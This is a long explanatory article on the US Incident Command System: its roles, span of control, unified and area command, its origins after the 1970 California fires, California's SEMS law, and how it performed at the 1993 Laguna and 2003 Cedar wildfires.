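# The Incident Command System: how a common structure lets unfamiliar agencies respond together, and whether one could work for AI emergencies

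## How the Incident Command System works

The Incident Command System (ICS) is a standard organization for emergency response. Every agency at an incident uses the same roles, the same terms and one chain of command, so people who have never met can quickly work together. California fire agencies designed the system after the wildfires of 1970, and in 2004 the US government required its use in emergencies through a national doctrine, the National Incident Management System (NIMS). According to *Course Introduction*, a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) training page, NIMS applies to everything from traffic accidents to major disasters. The mandate still holds, and under the Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01*, employees who may take part in a response must meet minimum training requirements.

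A serious emergency takes more kinds of skill than any one agency has. A wildfire at the edge of a town needs fire crews, but also police to close roads, medics, aircraft, mechanics and someone to feed several hundred people. The decisions also have to come fast and fit together, which is easier in a single organization with a boss. *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* (Moynihan, 2007) calls this a paradox, since the need for many skills favors a network of organizations and the need for speed favors a hierarchy. ICS lays a simple, temporary hierarchy over the network, and Moynihan calls the result a "hierarchical network". The responding organizations keep some autonomy, but their people work inside one structure for the length of the incident.

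### Roles and lines of authority

Every incident involves five functions: command, operations, planning, logistics, and finance/administration. One person can do all five at a car fire, but hundreds of people share them at a large wildfire. Much of ICS is a standard way of dividing up these functions.

The incident commander is responsible for the whole response. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*, an overview of the positions, lists the commander's main duties as setting objectives, strategy and immediate priorities, building an organization that suits the incident, and authorizing the incident action plan, which contains the objectives and assignments for the next period of work. The commander also authorizes information for the press. The *Operational System Description* (1981), an early manual of the system, requires the commander to approve all requests to order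 or release primary resources, meaning the main crews and equipment.

Three officers, called the command staff, report directly to the commander. An information officer deals with reporters and the public. A liaison officer is the contact for agencies that have sent help but don't share in command. A safety officer watches for hazards and can stop an unsafe act immediately, which is an unusual power in a system with such a strict chain of command.

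Four section chiefs, the general staff, run the remaining functions:

- **Operations** directs the work on the ground and in the air. Most people at an incident belong to this section, and everyone else supports them.
- **Planning** tracks the situation and the resources, and assembles the action plan. It can have separate units for checking people in, mapping the incident, keeping the files and sending people home.
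- **Logistics** supplies food, fuel, radios, buildings, vehicles and medical care for the responders themselves.
- **Finance/administration** records hours, handles contracts and injury claims, and works out costs. Agencies may have to divide those costs later. FIRESCOPE's *Managing Large Scale Incidents* (2020), a manual from the California program that developed ICS, even has a specialist who drafts cost-sharing agreements among them when the need arises.

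Section chiefs oversee branches, divisions and units, each with its own leader. The structure depends on unity of command, the rule that each person has one designated supervisor and takes orders only through that supervisor. If a county engine crew joins a division under a supervisor from the state fire agency, the crew takes its orders from that supervisor, even if the county's own fire chief is standing nearby. Without the rule, the crew could get contradictory instructions from two people with equally good claims to command it.

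### A shared vocabulary

A common chart is of little use if agencies use its terms differently, so the *Operational System Description* has standard names for functions, resources and facilities. Titles differ by level. An "officer" belongs to the command staff, a "chief" runs a section, a "director" runs a branch, a "supervisor" runs a division and a "leader" runs a unit. A responder from another state who meets a division supervisor knows roughly where that person sits in the structure without asking about their rank in their home agency.

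Resource names matter more in practice, because agencies order equipment from one another without seeing it first. If size or power affects what a resource can do, as with helicopters, its name includes a type that indicates its capability. A strike team is a set number of resources of the same kind and type, with a leader and common communications. FIRESCOPE's example is five fire engines under a battalion chief. A task force is a temporary mix of resources for a particular job, such as one engine and two ambulances. Someone who needs five engines can request one strike team and then radio one leader instead of five.

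Each resource is also classed as assigned (at work), available (ready for an assignment) or out of service. Whoever changes a resource's status normally has to report the change to the central record. Available crews wait in a staging area on three minutes' notice. Each incident should have only one command post, where the commander and planners work, and one base, which houses the main support operations. Radio traffic is in plain English, without codes, because one department's codes may be meaningless to another.

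### Growth, shrinkage and transfer of command

The organization grows from the top down, and only as needed. The first officer to arrive at a grass fire is the incident commander and is responsible for every function. If the fire spreads, the commander might name an operations chief first and keep planning and logistics, then hand those over as well. Section chiefs create units in the same way. Under the 1981 manual, if one person can manage all the major functions at once, the incident needs no further organization.

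This meets one of the original design requirements described by the US Forest Service, which was that agencies had to be able to use the system on routine days as well as in major emergencies. A crew that uses ICS only once in ten years will not know it when a major emergency comes. The organization also shrinks as the need for it falls. The planning section's demobilization unit writes a plan for releasing people and equipment, and task forces break up again into single resources.

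As an incident grows, command often has to pass to someone else, because the first person on the scene may have no training for what the incident becomes. Federal wildfire standards from the National Interagency Fire Center require a commander whose incident has outgrown his or her qualifications to keep managing it, within personal capability and span of control, until a replacement takes over. This keeps someone in command at all times, though that person may be unable to do everything the incident needs until the replacement arrives.

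Who takes over depends on qualifications and experience. FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) describes courses for individual positions, based on national minimum qualifications, so an agency that accepts a stranger as planning chief has some idea of what that person can do. A commander may also have a deputy, who must be equally qualified and ready to take over at any time. A briefing is central to any handover. In FIRESCOPE's checklists for large-scale incidents, most positions start with a briefing from the person in charge and end with an orderly transfer of command.

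For the largest incidents, agencies send incident management teams, whose members already cover the main command and staff positions. The Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Incident Command System* reports that 21 of these teams and 12,468 people were working in the Pacific Northwest at the peak of the 2015 fire season.

### Span of control

Span of control, the number of people or units that report to one supervisor, largely determines the shape of a big response. If every supervisor has five reports, 125 crews need 25 supervisors, those 25 need 5 above them, and those 5 need one person at the top. That makes 31 supervisors in three layers. With the same span, 625 crews would need 156 supervisors (125 + 25 + 5 + 1) in four layers.

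In general, if each supervisor has $s$ reports, then $k$ layers can direct $s^k$ crews, and they take

$$\frac{s^k - 1}{s - 1}$$

supervisors. At a span of five this stays close to one supervisor for every four crews, whatever the size of the incident. The layers grow much more slowly, since five times as many crews add only one. That is a large part of why the same structure can serve a small fire and a huge one: nobody's personal workload has to rise with the size of the incident.

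A wide span of control, meaning many direct reports per supervisor, saves staff and shortens the path to the top. But a supervisor with too many direct reports loses track of them, which on a fire line can get people killed. If supervisors take seven each, 125 crews need 22 supervisors (18 + 3 + 1) in three layers. If they take three each, the same crews need 64 supervisors (42 + 14 + 5 + 2 + 1) in five layers, and every message from the field passes through two more people before it reaches the top. These counts leave out the command staff and the planning, logistics and finance sections, so a real response needs more people in charge.

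Current doctrine recommends that each supervisor have between three and seven people reporting to them, with five as the optimum. FEMA's *NIMS Management*, a page from the same training program, describes the one-to-five ratio as a guideline and notes that good management often requires something quite different. The numbers have barely changed in four decades. The *Operational System Description* gives the same range, with five as a rule of thumb and exceptions such as the leader of a single crew, who normally supervises more than five people. The right number depends on the task, the danger and the distances involved. The manual's most useful advice is that commanders should expect growth and add supervisors early, because a rapid build-up is when too many people end up reporting to the same person.

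### Four arrangements for several agencies or several incidents

The description so far assumes one incident and one commander. ICS has other arrangements for when several agencies are legally responsible, or when several incidents draw on the same crews and equipment.

| Arrangement | Typical situation | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | One agency has the main responsibility in one jurisdiction | One incident commander | Objectives and plan for the incident |
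| Unified command | Several agencies have legal responsibility for one incident | Officials from those agencies, jointly | One list of objectives and one plan |
| Area command | Several incidents close together, or one very large incident with several commanders | An area commander, or several jointly | Overall objectives, and which incident gets scarce resources |
| Multiagency coordination | Several incidents strain the resources of a region | Agency representatives away from the scene | Priorities and the division of resources, with no orders to crews |

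Unified command exists because fires and floods cross jurisdictional boundaries, while an agency's legal authority normally stops at its own. It can also apply inside a single jurisdiction. The *Operational System Description* gives the example of an airliner that crashes in a national forest, where fire, medical and police agencies all have urgent but different aims. Under unified command, an official from each responsible agency works at the same command post, and together they set the objectives and the strategy. One operations chief then carries out the joint plan, so the officials do not each direct their own crews. The responsible agencies must all agree on the chief, who normally comes from the agency with the greatest jurisdictional involvement. Orders still follow a single line, and each crew has one supervisor. The manual also allows the command structure to include landowners and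 to invite advice from anyone with relevant expertise, including people outside government.

An area commander ranks one level above the incident commanders. According to FIRESCOPE, agencies should consider an area command when several major incidents are close together and compete for the same resources. A typical area command for wildfires covers two to seven incidents. The area commander sets priorities and moves crews and equipment accordingly. Incident commanders are formally under the area commander's authority, though they may disagree with these decisions and may have to change their tactics because a resource has gone elsewhere. FIRESCOPE still advises area commanders to leave them as much freedom as possible in carrying out their own plans. It also advises against placing the area command at one of the incidents it oversees, since people there will start to confuse the two jobs.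 Agencies have used area commands for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Northridge earthquake and an outbreak of Newcastle disease, a viral disease of poultry.

Multiagency coordination and area command both involve deciding who gets scarce resources, but they differ in their authority in the field. An area commander has a legal or delegated power to direct people, while multiagency coordination supports those who command by ranking incidents, finding equipment and passing information along. Much of this support takes place in an emergency operations center (EOC), the room or building from which a city, county or state supports a response. A mayor and department heads may meet there to make policy decisions beyond a commander's authority, such as how to keep the rest of the government running. Under FIRESCOPE's rules, they should stay out of the management of specific incidents.

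### One planning cycle

Each incident action plan covers one operational period, a fixed stretch of time that is often 12 or 24 hours. During each period, the staff prepares the plan for the next.

Suppose a fire has crossed from county land into a national forest. The county and the Forest Service have formed a unified command with 12-hour periods, and the next period starts at 6 a.m. The evening before, the two commanders agree on written objectives, such as holding the fire west of a certain road and finishing the evacuation of a canyon. The objectives have to reflect the policies and needs of both agencies, so this is when the commanders discuss the county's worry about houses and the Forest Service's worry about timber. If they waited until morning, they would have to settle the disagreement on the fire line.

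In the planning section, meanwhile, the situation unit maps the fire and the resources unit lists who has checked in and who is available. The operations chief uses this information to turn the objectives into assignments, deciding which division gets which strike teams and what each is to do. If the job takes two more crews than the incident has, the request goes to the commanders for approval and to logistics to fill. Logistics also has to confirm that it can feed, fuel and equip everyone in the plan. The communications unit assigns radio channels, and the safety officer checks for hazards and reviews the medical plan. The commanders may have to revise some objectives at this stage, for example by choosing a less ambitious line to hold if the crews cannot arrive by morning.

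The planning chief combines the pieces into one document, and both commanders sign it. At 6 a.m. the supervisors take their assignments to the crews, and the operations chief directs the work. During the shift, the planning section receives reports on the fire and on changes in crew status. It uses them to judge how well the plan is working and to write a new one for the shift that starts at 6 p.m.

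A short, simple incident does not need a written plan. The *Operational System Description* calls for one when several agencies contribute resources, several jurisdictions are involved, or people or equipment will change shifts. FEMA's *Lesson 3* has a similar list today and adds growing complexity. In each case, someone has to act on decisions made in their absence. The length of the planning cycle can also vary. Moynihan describes daily meetings and plans for the next 24 hours as usual, and notes that the frequency changes with the speed of the crisis.

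### Who holds command

ICS defines what a commander does much more precisely than which agency supplies one. This causes little trouble within a single jurisdiction, where the agency with jurisdiction designates the commander. At a large incident, several agencies may each have a plausible claim to command. Moynihan points out that the model requires responders to be loyal to whoever holds command but has no rule for choosing that person or agency. Responders often have to negotiate who will command, and sometimes they dispute it.

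Unified command eases the problem by letting agencies share command instead of fighting over it, but someone must still decide which agencies belong in the group, and the group must agree on an operations chief. For area command, FIRESCOPE recommends that agencies put the commander's authority and its limits in writing in advance. That is sensible, but it works only for combinations of agencies that someone anticipated.

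The difficulty comes from the premise of ICS, which *Combining structural forms in the search for policy tools* (Moynihan, 2008) describes as using a hierarchy to manage the network of responders that a crisis requires. The hierarchy is temporary, so a police chief who works under a fire commander this week will be that commander's equal again next week, with her own budget and her own mayor to answer to. Formal authority is therefore limited, and in the responses Moynihan studied, trust and good working relationships made it easier to coordinate and to assign responsibility. Familiarity with ICS also matters. In an earlier survey that Moynihan cites, experienced incident commanders said one of the system's weaker points was the difficulty of bringing in non-firefighting officials and private organizations, especially those that did not know ICS.

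If responders cannot tell who is in charge, the chart and the common terms lose much of their value. Some will wait for orders that never come. Others will act outside the command structure and without its knowledge, which responders call freelancing, and the commander will have to plan while nobody at the command post knows where those crews are.

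## The California fires of 1970 and the design of the system

The fires that led to ICS burned for 13 days, from September 22 to October 4, 1970. Southern California had gone about six months with little or no rain, and hot, dry winds drove the flames. The first serious fire was in the north, in the hills behind Oakland, where a man lit dry grass with a match and 36 homes burned down in less than two hours. Four days later, wind brought down power lines east of San Diego and started the Laguna fire. Wildfire Today reports that it traveled 30 miles in its first 24 hours, destroyed 382 homes and killed eight civilians. The Wildland Firefighter Foundation's *Laguna Fire* (2023) counts 1,800 people from 70 fire departments and agencies at that one fire.

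Sources differ on the losses. Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, a Forest Service report on the research program that followed, gives 16 deaths, half a million acres and nearly 700 structures. The state's record of the fires, *California Aflame* (Phillips, 1971), lists 722 homes lost, while Moynihan gives 885. US Deadly Events' *1970 — Sep 22-Oct 4, CA Wildfires*, a compilation of press and official accounts, lists 773 separate fires and final death tolls ranging from 11 to 16. The figures probably differ partly because Chase counts only southern California, while the state's record also includes the Oakland fire. The state put the combined cost of firefighting and damage at $233 million.

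### What went wrong, and the rule for each failure

Chase describes cooperation among the federal, state, county and local fire services as sound. But they had no central source of current information about the region, which made it difficult and sometimes impossible to rank the fires and decide where to send scarce crews. Each agency made its own requests for help. EMSI's *History of ICS*, an unofficial history by a consultancy, describes fire engines heading north passing others heading south. Several agencies set up separate command posts and camps for the same fire.

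At the time, the usual model for fighting a big fire was the Large Fire Organization, which Second World War veterans had based on their military experience. A "fire boss" supervised a plans chief and a "line boss", who ran the work on the ground. According to EMSI, this organization could take in other agencies but had no strong way to coordinate them.

The US Forest Service later listed eight failures from this period and considered unclear or missing objectives probably the worst. The table pairs each failure with the part of ICS that addresses it, and adds the regional problem that Chase describes.

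| Failure | Remedy in the new design |
|---|---|
| Too many people reported to one supervisor | A span of control of three to seven, with extra layers as the incident grows |
| Agencies used different organizational structures | One organization per incident, with the same five functions everywhere |
| Information was missing or unreliable | Planning units that track the situation and every crew's status |
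| Radios were inadequate and incompatible | A communications plan for each incident, shared frequencies and plain English |
| Agencies hardly planned together | One incident action plan for each operational period |
| Terms differed | Standard names for positions, facilities and types of equipment |
| Lines of authority were unclear | One supervisor per person, and unified command where several agencies are responsible |
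| Objectives were unclear or unstated | Objectives from the commander before anyone makes assignments |
| Nobody had a picture of the whole region | A separate system for multiagency coordination |

Some of these remedies were much easier to put into practice than others. Using plain English costs almost nothing, but two agencies can share a frequency only if both have radios that can tune to it and the owner gives permission. The partner agencies signed a frequency-sharing agreement in March 1980, more than nine years after the fires. It let them use certain channels in emergencies with the owner's consent.

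### From fire mapping to a command system

The Incident Command System came out of research that Congress had funded for other purposes. A House subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research at Riverside, California, and Fort Collins, Colorado. It wanted the Riverside laboratory to concentrate on aircraft that could detect and map fires and send that information to command centers in real time. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, an official timeline, dates the approval of funds to 1971. The Forest Service and the main fire agencies then analyzed the problem together and quickly concluded that, besides maps, agencies needed a way to use the information in joint planning. According to EMSI, nobody discussed a new organization for the fire line until 1972.

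That year six California agencies joined the Forest Service in a program called FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). The six were the state forestry department, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the Los Angeles city fire department, and the fire departments of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara counties. Their stated aim was a "quantum jump" in the region's ability to coordinate agencies and divide up crews when several fires burned at once. A technical team of agency staff and private contractors followed in 1973. Stambler and Barbera (2011), in *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, reconstructed the work from documents and interviews with central participants, and described a long process of development and consensus.

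The team produced ICS for the scene of an incident and the Multiagency Coordination System (MACS) for the region. A conceptual design for ICS came out in March 1974 under the name Field Command Operations System, which the team changed three months later to emphasize the incident. The team also borrowed a good deal from the Large Fire Organization, especially its planning function, and kept its cards for tracking crews. According to EMSI, American veterans had seen the French military use such cards for artillery.

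### Four design requirements

The US Forest Service says four requirements became clear early in the work. The system had to be usable every day, suit incidents of any kind and size, be standard enough for people from different agencies and regions to join one structure quickly, and be cost effective.

Standardizing a structure so that every agency recognizes it makes it harder to adapt to unusual cases. The designers fixed the functions and titles but let the number of positions vary. Robert Irwin, who became program manager in 1975, recalled that the system had to work for a dumpster fire as well as for a high-rise fire or a flood. By 1976 the designers were removing names that applied only to fires. The "suppression and rescue" section, for example, became "operations."

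ICS had to be used daily because small incidents can grow. If a county department ran its own system on ordinary days and used ICS only with other agencies, it would have to switch systems partway through a fire, probably just as the fire was growing out of control. Chase therefore considers adoption throughout each agency central to the program's success. This was a lot to ask of fire departments, which had to change how they handled even the calls they answered alone.

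The designers preferred equipment that cost more to buy and less to run, because agencies found it easier to get a single large sum than a permanent increase in their budgets. In 1978 California voters passed Proposition 13, which strained local operating budgets and made such increases even harder to get. A preliminary estimate suggested that the full design could save more than 15 percent of the region's average annual cost of fire protection and fire losses combined. The estimate was based on a 1974 study, done before anyone had used the system at a large fire.

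### Agreement among agencies that could walk away

FIRESCOPE's newsletter, *Update*, described participation around 1981 as "strictly voluntary", with no law or official order requiring it. An agency that disliked the design could leave, so the design had to preserve most of what the agencies cared about. In Chase's account, each agency kept full command authority within its own jurisdiction unless it expressly agreed otherwise. Crews on loan generally stayed under their own supervisors, who took direction from the responsible agency. The regional coordination center had no operational authority of its own.

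Outsiders found this hard to believe. Irwin told Stambler and Barbera that the center impressed Vice President Mondale when he visited during the 1980 fire season, and that five Army colonels then came to see it. Each took Irwin aside to ask who was really in charge. He answered that no one person had command and that the center ran on a process and a series of forms.

Decisions about the program went through a board of directors, an operations team, a task force and groups of specialists, all with members from the partner agencies. The U.S. Forest Service's *FIRESCOPE Development and Implementation Charter* (1980) explains that this process was meant to give the agencies "ownership" of the results. They began with general concepts, which the technical team accepted in 1974, and worked down to details. FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981) includes decisions as small as a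 policy meeting's acceptance of the term "strike team" in August 1975. In 1976 the board approved the operations team for a six-month trial, and kept it only after every member had agreed in writing. The next year the board rejected a third draft of the decision process itself, then approved a fourth that included the board's changes, and by 1979 it had asked for a sixth.

The agencies formally agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, four years after the program began, but Chase calls consensus "an elusive goal". All the partners accepted the basic concepts, but they did not endorse every part of the final design, which was the researchers' best judgment. The partners could not agree on how to set up the communications system or on standards for data processing. Partly for that reason, the researchers specified some components only as lists of what the equipment should be able to do.

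The partners also resisted some of the bills. In 1978 the board agreed that the Forest Service would pay 25 percent of the annual cost of running the coordination system, because it administered a quarter of the region. The other 75 percent was the state and local share, but the board held that the state should pay all of it, which suited the city and county departments. In 1980 the board decided against admitting more agencies on the grounds that the Office of Emergency Services already represented them.

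Field experience was mixed. The Los Angeles city fire department tried parts of ICS at a high-rise fire in 1976 and adopted the whole system for all its responses in 1978. That year the Pacoima fire, in the Angeles National Forest, became the first large incident that agencies officially managed under ICS, but after a few days they went back to the Large Fire Organization. According to EMSI, this happened because people had not been properly trained, agencies had not brought ICS into their daily work, and some were trying to run the old and new systems together. The requirement for daily use was supposed to prevent very similar confusion.

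In November 1978 the board's members signed a commitment to implement ICS. By 1980 the state forestry department, the Office of Emergency Services and the other partners had formally adopted it. The State Board of Fire Services also endorsed it.

The program was fairly cheap for what it produced. According to FIRESCOPE's 1988 progress report, *Past, Current and Future Directions*, design work from 1972 to 1977 cost the Forest Service $5 million. The plan for putting the system into use called for another $16.2 million in federal money, but Congress voted the funds a year at a time, and the newsletter *Update* lists only $6.8 million for fiscal years 1978 to 1981. State and local partners had contributed an estimated $4.3 million, starting in 1972 according to the newsletter but in 1978 according to the 1980 charter. The design work, the listed federal funds and the partners' contributions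 total about $16 million, or 7 percent of what the fires of 1970 had cost in 13 days, without adjusting for inflation.

The charter projected that state and local agencies would contribute $11.4 million from 1981 to 1985, including $9 million in kind through training, testing, data collection, facilities and equipment. A budget for a common system that counts only hardware will miss most of this contribution.

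### The 1982 exercise and the national version

In 1982 the coordination center at Riverside held the program's first system-wide test, an exercise called "Top Hat". It simulated several major wildfires burning at once in southern California in peak fire-season conditions, roughly as in 1970. The 1988 progress report concludes that the exercise proved MACS to be a vital part of mutual aid and of keeping track of fires and crews. But the program was judging its own work, and the report gives no figures to support that conclusion. An exercise is also an easier test of how agencies share scarce crews than a real emergency, because no agency's own community is in danger.

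Federal funding ended the same year. The progress report estimates that about 60 percent of the whole system was complete. EMSI, citing the Forest Service's final report, puts ICS at nearly 90 percent complete and MACS at only 40 percent. MACS was the part that dealt with the first problem of 1970, too many fires for the available crews.

ICS also spread more widely than MACS. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group, which coordinates the fire programs of federal and state agencies, studied ICS in 1980 and the next year accepted a recommendation to develop it for national use. In 1982 FIRESCOPE revised its ICS documents to match the terms and organization of the national version, the National Interagency Incident Management System. MACS, by EMSI's account, stayed largely within California for two decades. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* argues that successive revisions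 of ICS simplified the original design in several key areas and let important management functions wither.

FIRESCOPE survived the loss of federal money. Fire chiefs from northern California joined during the 1980s, and in 1987 the program dropped "Southern" from its full name. It was still developing its coordination system, the less finished half of its design, in January 2026, when it issued a new edition of its *Multi-Agency Coordination System Publication*. In Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California*, the state's fire and rescue chief says that because of the program, an engine crew from the south can drive to a fire in the north and learn on the way which radio frequencies to use, where the base camp is and who is in command.

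### California's law of 1992

California's agencies had so far adopted ICS by choice. In October 1991 another fire burned through the hills of Oakland and Berkeley, where the 1970 fires had begun. The legislature responded the next year with Senate Bill 1841, which added section 8607 to the Government Code. The Commission on State Mandates' *Test Claim CSM-4506, Final Staff Analysis* (2006) attributes the section to events during the 1991 fire.

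Section 8607 told the Office of Emergency Services to create, by regulation, a Standardized Emergency Management System (SEMS) for every emergency response agency in the state. Two of its four parts, ICS and MACS, came from FIRESCOPE. The third was mutual aid, including a 1950 agreement under which California's cities, counties and state government help one another in disasters. The fourth was the "operational area", which links the local governments of each county with one another and with the state. The rules, reproduced in the California Emergency Management Agency's *Regulations for the Standardized Emergency Management System SEMS*, took effect on September 2, 1994, and require agencies to use ICS in the field.

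The statute required state agencies to use SEMS. Local agencies had to use it by December 1, 1996, if they wanted state money for the personnel costs of a response. Those that didn't could still get help with repairs and other nonpersonnel costs.

State disaster aid generally covered up to 75 percent of eligible costs, which excluded the normal wages of regular emergency staff. A county with $1 million in eligible personnel costs, such as overtime, after a flood could lose up to $750,000 in aid if it had ignored SEMS, but the state would still help rebuild its bridges. The penalty was heaviest after long responses with many people, where a common structure is most useful. Counties that rarely had such emergencies had less to lose by ignoring SEMS.

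The law left each agency's existing legal roles and responsibilities in place, as the bargain that held FIRESCOPE together had done. A county had to organize its response in the same way as its neighbors but gave up no authority to them. The current text, *California Government Code section 8607*, still has this protection and makes funding depend on using the system. It also requires the Office of Emergency Services to complete a review within 180 days of each declared disaster.

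San Bernardino County thought local agencies had little real choice about using SEMS. In December 1995 it filed a claim under the California constitution's rule on state reimbursement for programs that the state imposes on local governments. The Commission on State Mandates, which decides such claims, argued that SEMS was optional for local agencies and that the funding condition was only an incentive. In 2002 the Los Angeles County Superior Court found the county's position more persuasive, but sent the case back to the commission to decide whether the state had to pay. In March 2006 the commission's staff recommended denying the claim, relying on a 2003 state supreme court decision and other cases. The statute's wording supports the staff's position, since it lets a local agency refuse, but a county that refused would have to explain to its taxpayers why they were paying the whole overtime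 bill for a disaster.

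## Wildfires after adoption: how trained agencies adapt, and when a fire moves too fast

California's 1992 law gave agencies a strong reason to adopt ICS, but it could not make them good at using it. Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a fire department that used it well, and tried to explain how such a bureaucratic system could work in changing conditions. According to organization theory, bureaucracies, with their standard procedures, specialized jobs, written rules and ranks, normally do well in steady conditions and badly when conditions change. ICS has all of those features, yet the department used it to build temporary organizations that were both flexible and reliable at dangerous, fast-changing scenes.

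The study was inductive, so Bigley and Roberts built their explanation from what they found in the department rather than testing a hypothesis. They credited ways of changing the structure during an incident, freedom to improvise within limits, and methods for keeping people's understanding of the incident consistent. A study of one department can show how ICS works when it is used well, but not how common that is.

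### How a practiced department adapts

The commander builds up the organization while the work is under way, and can reorganize it if the plan changes. Suppose crews are fighting a warehouse fire from inside when the roof starts to sag. The commander orders everyone out, counts them and reorganizes them around a new aim, keeping the fire away from the building next door. The old assignments no longer apply, but nobody has to invent new positions or explain what a division supervisor does.

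People switch roles as the structure changes. The captain of the first engine to arrive might command the incident for ten minutes, supervise a division for two hours and then go back to leading a crew. This works because ICS defines each job independently of who holds it, so the captain can step into a position that someone else has just left.

Authority can also shift without anyone changing position on the organization chart. If the warehouse turns out to contain chemicals, a junior hazardous materials specialist may know better than the commander how close crews can safely go. The specialist then makes that decision in practice, though the commander is still formally responsible and orders still go through the usual supervisors.

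The department also let crews improvise when standard routines did not fit, provided that they were still working toward the incident's goals. These limits matter because crews that improvise can lose track of the wider situation, argue about priorities, or do the job worse.

Finally, people have to keep a shared picture of the incident. A division supervisor knows one side of the fire in detail, while the commander needs a rougher picture of the whole. Reports and briefings keep the two consistent, but a change on one side can make the commander's picture wrong within minutes. Moynihan cites Bigley and Roberts on how hard it is to keep a shared picture among people from different places, who have seen different things and drawn different conclusions.

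All of this requires enough officers to fill the positions and a way for them to talk to one another. Large fires at the edge of cities have often left departments short of both.

### Laguna Beach, 1993

The Laguna fire of 1993 (not the 1970 fire of the same name) burned in and around Laguna Beach, Orange County. According to Moynihan, it destroyed 441 homes, burned 14,337 acres and caused $528 million in damage. At one point it was burning 100 acres a minute, with flames nearly 100 feet long. Moynihan's average of 45 acres a minute over the first six hours must be slightly too high, because that would come to 16,200 acres, more than the fire burned in total. The average could have been at most about 40 acres a minute.

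The Orange County and Laguna Beach fire departments formed a unified command, as the doctrine recommends. But two other major fires in the area had already drawn away crews and equipment, and help hours away did little good against a fire moving at six miles an hour. Responders had no lines that held until the morning of October 28, and in the meantime many decisions passed to people in the field. Even with weak central control, more than 26,000 people evacuated and nobody died.

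Moynihan relies mainly on a study by Michael Rohde, an Orange County battalion chief with 35 years of service. Government Technology describes the study as an influential set of best practices and traces it to six California fires of the early 1990s, including Laguna, which together killed 30 people and burned 4,907 structures.

Most responders in the cases Moynihan examined were well trained and experienced in ICS. Laguna is therefore better evidence about speed than the Cedar fire ten years later, which also moved very fast but reached a badly prepared city.

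### San Diego County, 2003

The Cedar fire started in the Cleveland National Forest and was first reported at about 5:37 p.m. on October 25, 2003. According to 100 Fires Project (2023), it had reached the town of Lakeside by 3 a.m. and the city of Poway by 5 a.m. That was less than eleven and a half hours after the first report, which is shorter than a normal 12-hour operational period. Later that day the fire burned through parts of San Diego and crossed two interstate highways.

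The California Department of Forestry and Fire Protection counts 280,278 acres burned, 2,232 structures destroyed and 14 people killed, one of them a firefighter. Moynihan gives 193,646 acres and 335 damaged structures. His structure count probably covers just the city, since he relies mainly on the San Diego fire department's own report.

More agencies joined as the fire crossed boundaries. The Forest Service set up the first command, the state forestry department sent a management team when the fire left federal land, and San Diego's fire department joined when the fire entered the city. The San Diego department's report, as quoted by Moynihan, says that several times over many hours, plans were obsolete before there was a command structure to carry them out. Because the central command could not keep up, responders set up additional commands, which is close to what happened in 1970.

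Cedar was one of 13 wildfires in southern California that autumn. The most detailed account of how responders coped is Mission-Centered Solutions and Guidance Group's *Southern California Firestorm 2003* (2003). The two consulting firms worked with federal employees and interviewed 107 people from at least 12 agencies within weeks of the fires. They began by asking each person about their best success and did not try to write a complete history, so the interviews are better evidence of what responders did than of how often it worked.

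### Why command came too late

One of the 2003 fires grew from 500 to 31,000 acres in four hours, doubling about every 40 minutes. At that rate, a two-hour-old map shows the fire at an eighth of its current size. Interviewees told Mission-Centered Solutions and Guidance Group that the usual planning cycle did not work, that plans rarely stayed valid beyond six hours, and that some were out of date before anyone handed them out.

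Other parts of the system had similar trouble, and people found ways around it.

| Part of the system | Problem in 2003 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Check-in and staging | Crews went straight to the fire, so commanders lost track of them | Supervisors briefed crews at small collection points, and staff later went out to count them |
| Incident action plan | It described a fire that had already moved | Some teams wrote shorter plans with the main objectives and held more briefings |
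| Radio | City and county radios could not reach state and federal ones | Leaders met in person, used cell phones and paired crews that had different radios |
| Picture of the fire | The fire split and moved in several directions | Aircraft reported its position, or retired firefighters, police and residents watched from high ground |
| Management teams | Teams had to wait for an order number before they could leave | An area command briefed incoming teams while they were still at home |

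Nearly every interviewee named radio as the biggest problem. Incompatible radios had also been one of the failures of 1970. Since then, California's city and county departments had moved to an 800 MHz system that did not work with the VHF radios of the state and federal agencies. As one fire entered a city, two groups were organizing crews to protect houses, and neither knew about the other. Their leaders eventually found each other and sorted it out in person. Interviewees considered such meetings the best remedy, though a supervisor in a meeting cannot always update her crews.

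Some of the delay was administrative. The incident commanders thought agencies could save as much as 36 hours by letting a top-level management team set off before its order was processed. The Cedar fire had reached Poway in about 12 hours. Agencies were also slow to request an area command, because southern California normally relied on FIRESCOPE's coordination system to divide crews among fires.

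Commanders also made mistakes. Most interviewees said they had spent too long trying to contain the edges of the fires and should have started by defending neighborhoods. A better command structure could have helped them carry out that strategy more efficiently without correcting it.

Even so, practice cannot fully remove the problem of speed. The responders at Laguna knew the system and still fell behind. Someone has to locate the fire, decide what to do and get orders to crews, who then have to drive there. Training and good radios make each step faster, but each still takes time. If the fire changes faster than people can complete these steps, the orders will be out of date.

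### Independent action and freelancing

When no working command could reach them, some crews waited for orders and others acted. Both choices caused problems. Some homes burned within sight of fire engines, and in one area that the fire had overrun, supervisors could not account for crews they feared were lost for several hours. Most people who spoke to Mission-Centered Solutions and Guidance Group thought that acting had turned out much better than waiting. But they were judging with hindsight, and crews that saved homes probably found it easier to talk about what they did than crews that got in the way.

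Almost all the interviewees insisted that independent action was different from freelancing. They used "independent action" to mean focused work toward what they knew the commander wanted, at a time when nobody could give effective orders. Freelancing meant working without that guidance, which could be useless or dangerous. They also agreed that firefighters should never ignore orders or reassign themselves while an effective command exists.

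Both kinds of action can look alike, since in each case a crew does something nobody told it to do. They differ in whether a working command exists and whether the crew knows the command's aims. A crew with a dead radio can't easily tell whether it has no commander or just can't hear one, so the difference is clearer afterwards than during the fire.

The more successful commanders picked three or four priorities and told crews in advance what they were trying to achieve and how much risk was acceptable. They then left tactics to supervisors on the ground. This is a large-scale version of the limited improvisation that Bigley and Roberts found. One wildland fire crew superintendent said the written plan reached him at about 10 a.m., "and we were already doing it".

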